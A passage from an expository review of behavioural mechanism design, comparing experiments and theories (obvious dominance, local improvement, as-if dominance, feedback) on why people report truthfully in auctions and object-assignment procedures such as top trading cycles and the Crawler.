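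In the gradual version of top trading cycles, each person names an office and has to name another if someone else gets it. Honesty is a dominant strategy here too, but not an obviously dominant one, because a person who names her favourite office first may end up keeping her own, while she might get her second choice by naming it first.

In the experiment, 200 students at the University of Osaka played 20 rounds in groups of five. Chernulich and colleagues chose the preferences so that honesty would lead to the same assignment under all four procedures. In the table, efficiency is the total score of the assignments people received, as a percentage of the total if everyone had been honest.

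| | Efficiency | Honest first choice | Honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual Crawler | 93% | 94% | 63% |
| Static Crawler | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Gradual top trading cycles | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Static top trading cycles | 86% | 69% | 66% |

The Crawler did poorly in its static version and better in its gradual one, while top trading cycles did worse when made gradual. So neither the Crawler's rule nor the stages alone can explain its success. Chernulich and colleagues think the series of safe stop-or-continue decisions made the difference.

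The evidence is limited, with only two sessions for each procedure. The efficiency gap between the gradual Crawler and static top trading cycles is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same session. "Honest throughout" is also a stricter test in the gradual versions, because people may have several chances to make a mistake.

Safe decisions don't guarantee a good result either. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2026) tested the uniform rule, which the manager used earlier to divide hours of work. In one version, people decided one unit at a time whether to stop or continue, and honesty was obviously dominant. Individual decisions were more honest than with direct reports, but the group reached the right allocation no more often. The researchers think mistakes accumulated over the many steps. A version in which people received feedback before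 making their final reports did better, although honesty was not obviously dominant in it.

### Openness that breaks dominance

The claim that openness can make people more honest, even when honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, is based on several experiments. Kagel and Levin (2009) compared a sealed Vickrey auction for several identical items with two versions of Ausubel's rising-price auction. Bids were closest to the bidders' true values in the version that announced when others reduced their demand. Honesty was only an ex post equilibrium in that version, but a dominant strategy in the other two auctions.

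Bó and Hakimov (2020) compared three versions of deferred acceptance. In the standard version, students submitted a full ranking. In the other two, they applied to one university at a time and learned whether it had rejected them. One of these also announced the universities' admission cutoffs after each step. Both step-by-step versions led to more straightforward applications and more stable assignments than the standard one. Most of the improvement came from applying step by step rather than from the cutoffs, and Bó and Hakimov attribute it mainly to the feedback. A student who skips her favourite university for a safer one and is rejected anyway can still apply to her favourite.

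Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2019) also compared static and dynamic deferred acceptance, and Nagel and Saitto count their study among those in which openness helped. But in a dynamic version that Echenique, Wilson and Yariv (2016) tested, people often skipped partners they should have approached, and only about half of the final assignments were stable.

Nagel and Saitto explain the successes with as-if dominance. Truth-telling still looks dominant to people who overlook how others might react to them, so an open mechanism doesn't weaken their incentive to be truthful, and it makes poor choices easier to spot.

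Obvious dominance can't account for these results, since honesty wasn't even dominant in the more successful versions.

### Comparing neighbouring strategies

Zhang proposes that people can find a dominant strategy by comparing similar options. Suppose an item is worth $3.50 to a bidder, who can bid any whole number of dollars from 0 to 7, and nobody wins a tie. Her dominant bid is $4. To compare $4 directly with $7, she has to consider highest rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, because her choice matters in all three cases. But $6 and $7 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is $6. A bid of $7 then wins at a loss, so $6 is better. By the same reasoning, $5 is better than $6, and $4 is better than $5. If she starts too low, similar steps lead her up to $4.

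A mechanism is *local improvement solvable* if such steps always end at a dominant strategy, wherever a person starts and whichever improvements she makes. This depends on which strategies count as neighbours. Neighbouring bids are one step apart, and neighbouring rankings differ by a swap of two adjacent entries.

If a strategy-proof rule assigns objects without using chance, and people may have any strict ranking, such a swap can only move Nora from one of the swapped objects to the other. Suppose she gets x by submitting one ranking and a different object, y, by submitting the other. If the first is her true ranking, it must put x above y, or she would gain by submitting the second. If the second is her true ranking, it must put y above x. The two rankings disagree only about the swapped pair, so x and y must be that pair. If Nora would get c, she will therefore still get it after swapping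 a and b.

In a clock auction, a bidder makes these comparisons one after another. Leaving at 6 or staying until 7 is a choice between neighbouring bids, and it matters only if her last rival leaves at 6. Watching a passive clock can draw her attention to the same comparison. According to Zhang, this may be why a passive clock helps, although it doesn't make honesty obviously dominant.

A dominant strategy can be easy to find through local improvement even when it is not obviously dominant. In Zhang's *pick-a-number game*, suppose Nora and Felix each choose a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. Nora should choose 10, because raising her number by 1 earns her 1 more whatever Felix does. But 10 is not obviously dominant, because it earns her only 10 if Felix chooses 0, while choosing 0 earns her 200 if he chooses 10. Zhang proves that no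 strategy-proof multi-stage version of the game makes choosing 10 obviously dominant either.

An obviously dominant strategy can still be hard to find, as in chess. Suppose White has a strategy that always wins. It is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other strategy can do better. Searching for it by comparing neighbouring strategies, which differ in a single move, doesn't solve the problem. If White's plan contains two mistakes, and correcting the first would lead to the position where White makes the second, neither correction helps by itself. A player who improves a plan one move at a time can therefore get stuck.

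Pycia and Troyan (2023) use chess to motivate a stricter standard, *strong obvious dominance*, which doesn't rely on people planning ahead. The recommended move must be at least as good as any alternative, even if the person plays as badly as possible after the recommended move and as well as possible after the alternative. White's winning strategy fails this test. In a serial dictatorship where people take turns, picking one's favourite remaining object passes it, because each person chooses only once.

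Even a strongly obviously dominant strategy can be hard to find. If the only aim is to solve a Sudoku with a unique solution, entering the correct digits is strongly obviously dominant, since any wrong digit guarantees failure. People don't have to think about other players, but they still have to work out the digits. Li acknowledges that obvious dominance doesn't account for this kind of difficulty either.

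### Which explanation do the experiments support?

Li's comparison of sealed bids with a clock auction can't separate the explanations, because the clock makes truth-telling obviously dominant but also leads people to compare neighbouring bids and lets them see rivals leave. Running a serial dictatorship only once rules out learning from earlier rounds. But it doesn't separate the first two explanations, because choosing an object in turn is an obviously dominant decision that also involves comparing adjacent entries in a ranking.

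The passive clock separates obviousness from the other explanations, since it improved bidding without changing the strategic form of the auction. But we can't tell from it whether people compared neighbouring bids or learned from watching their own bids succeed or fail. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch also fitted models of how people decide. With a clock, even a passive one, the model that described bids best was one in which people consider at each price whether to stop or continue, while a model in which they evaluate all bids at once did better without a clock. This agrees with Zhang's account, but people might have learned to think this way from the feedback.

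Changing only the description of an auction can have little effect. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) told some bidders that the others' bids set a price, and that their own bid decided only whether they bought at that price. This is why honesty is dominant in a second-price auction, but these bidders bid no more honestly than those given the usual description. Zhang points out that the new description didn't lead bidders to compare neighbouring bids. However, a similar description did make people more honest in a median vote.

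Bó and Hakimov's experiment with pick-an-object mechanisms provides the strongest evidence that people find a dominant strategy more easily when it is obviously dominant. Participants either submitted a ranking, picked objects from successive menus at the risk of rejection, or used a mechanism with obviously dominant strategies. The table shows how often they were truthful.

| | Ranking | Pick-an-object | Obviously dominant |
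|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, simpler priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, other priorities | 35% | 55% | not possible |

Picking from menus encourages people to compare objects that are next to each other in their rankings, but it doesn't make honesty obviously dominant. In the serial dictatorship, menus raised honesty by three percentage points, which is not significant, while making honesty obviously dominant added another 23. But people received better objects when they picked from menus than when they submitted rankings, and making honesty obviously dominant didn't improve their objects further. Many of the remaining mistakes when people picked from menus may therefore have been harmless.

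The Osaka experiment casts doubt on the feedback explanation. In both gradual procedures, people learned when someone else had received the object they had chosen, but one procedure did best and the other did worst. The result is also hard to reconcile with Zhang's account, because gradual top trading cycles asks for one object at a time too. Nagel and Saitto's measure of simplicity doesn't explain the result either. It counts the options that remain after removing any whose best outcome is no better than another's worst, and Chernulich and colleagues calculate a complexity of 15 for both static procedures and 5 for both gradual ones.

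The idea that people overlook others' reactions is the hardest to test with these experiments. It fits the success of Ausubel's auction with public announcements, but so does learning from what others do. Seeing rivals leave also helped in the single-item clock auction, where no reaction from rivals could have made honest bidding costly, so openness can help for other reasons. A more direct test would compare two online auctions, one that hides the leading bid and one that reveals it. Only the first is as-if dominant, so Nagel and Saitto's theory gives a reason to expect worse bidding in the second, even though its bidders know more.
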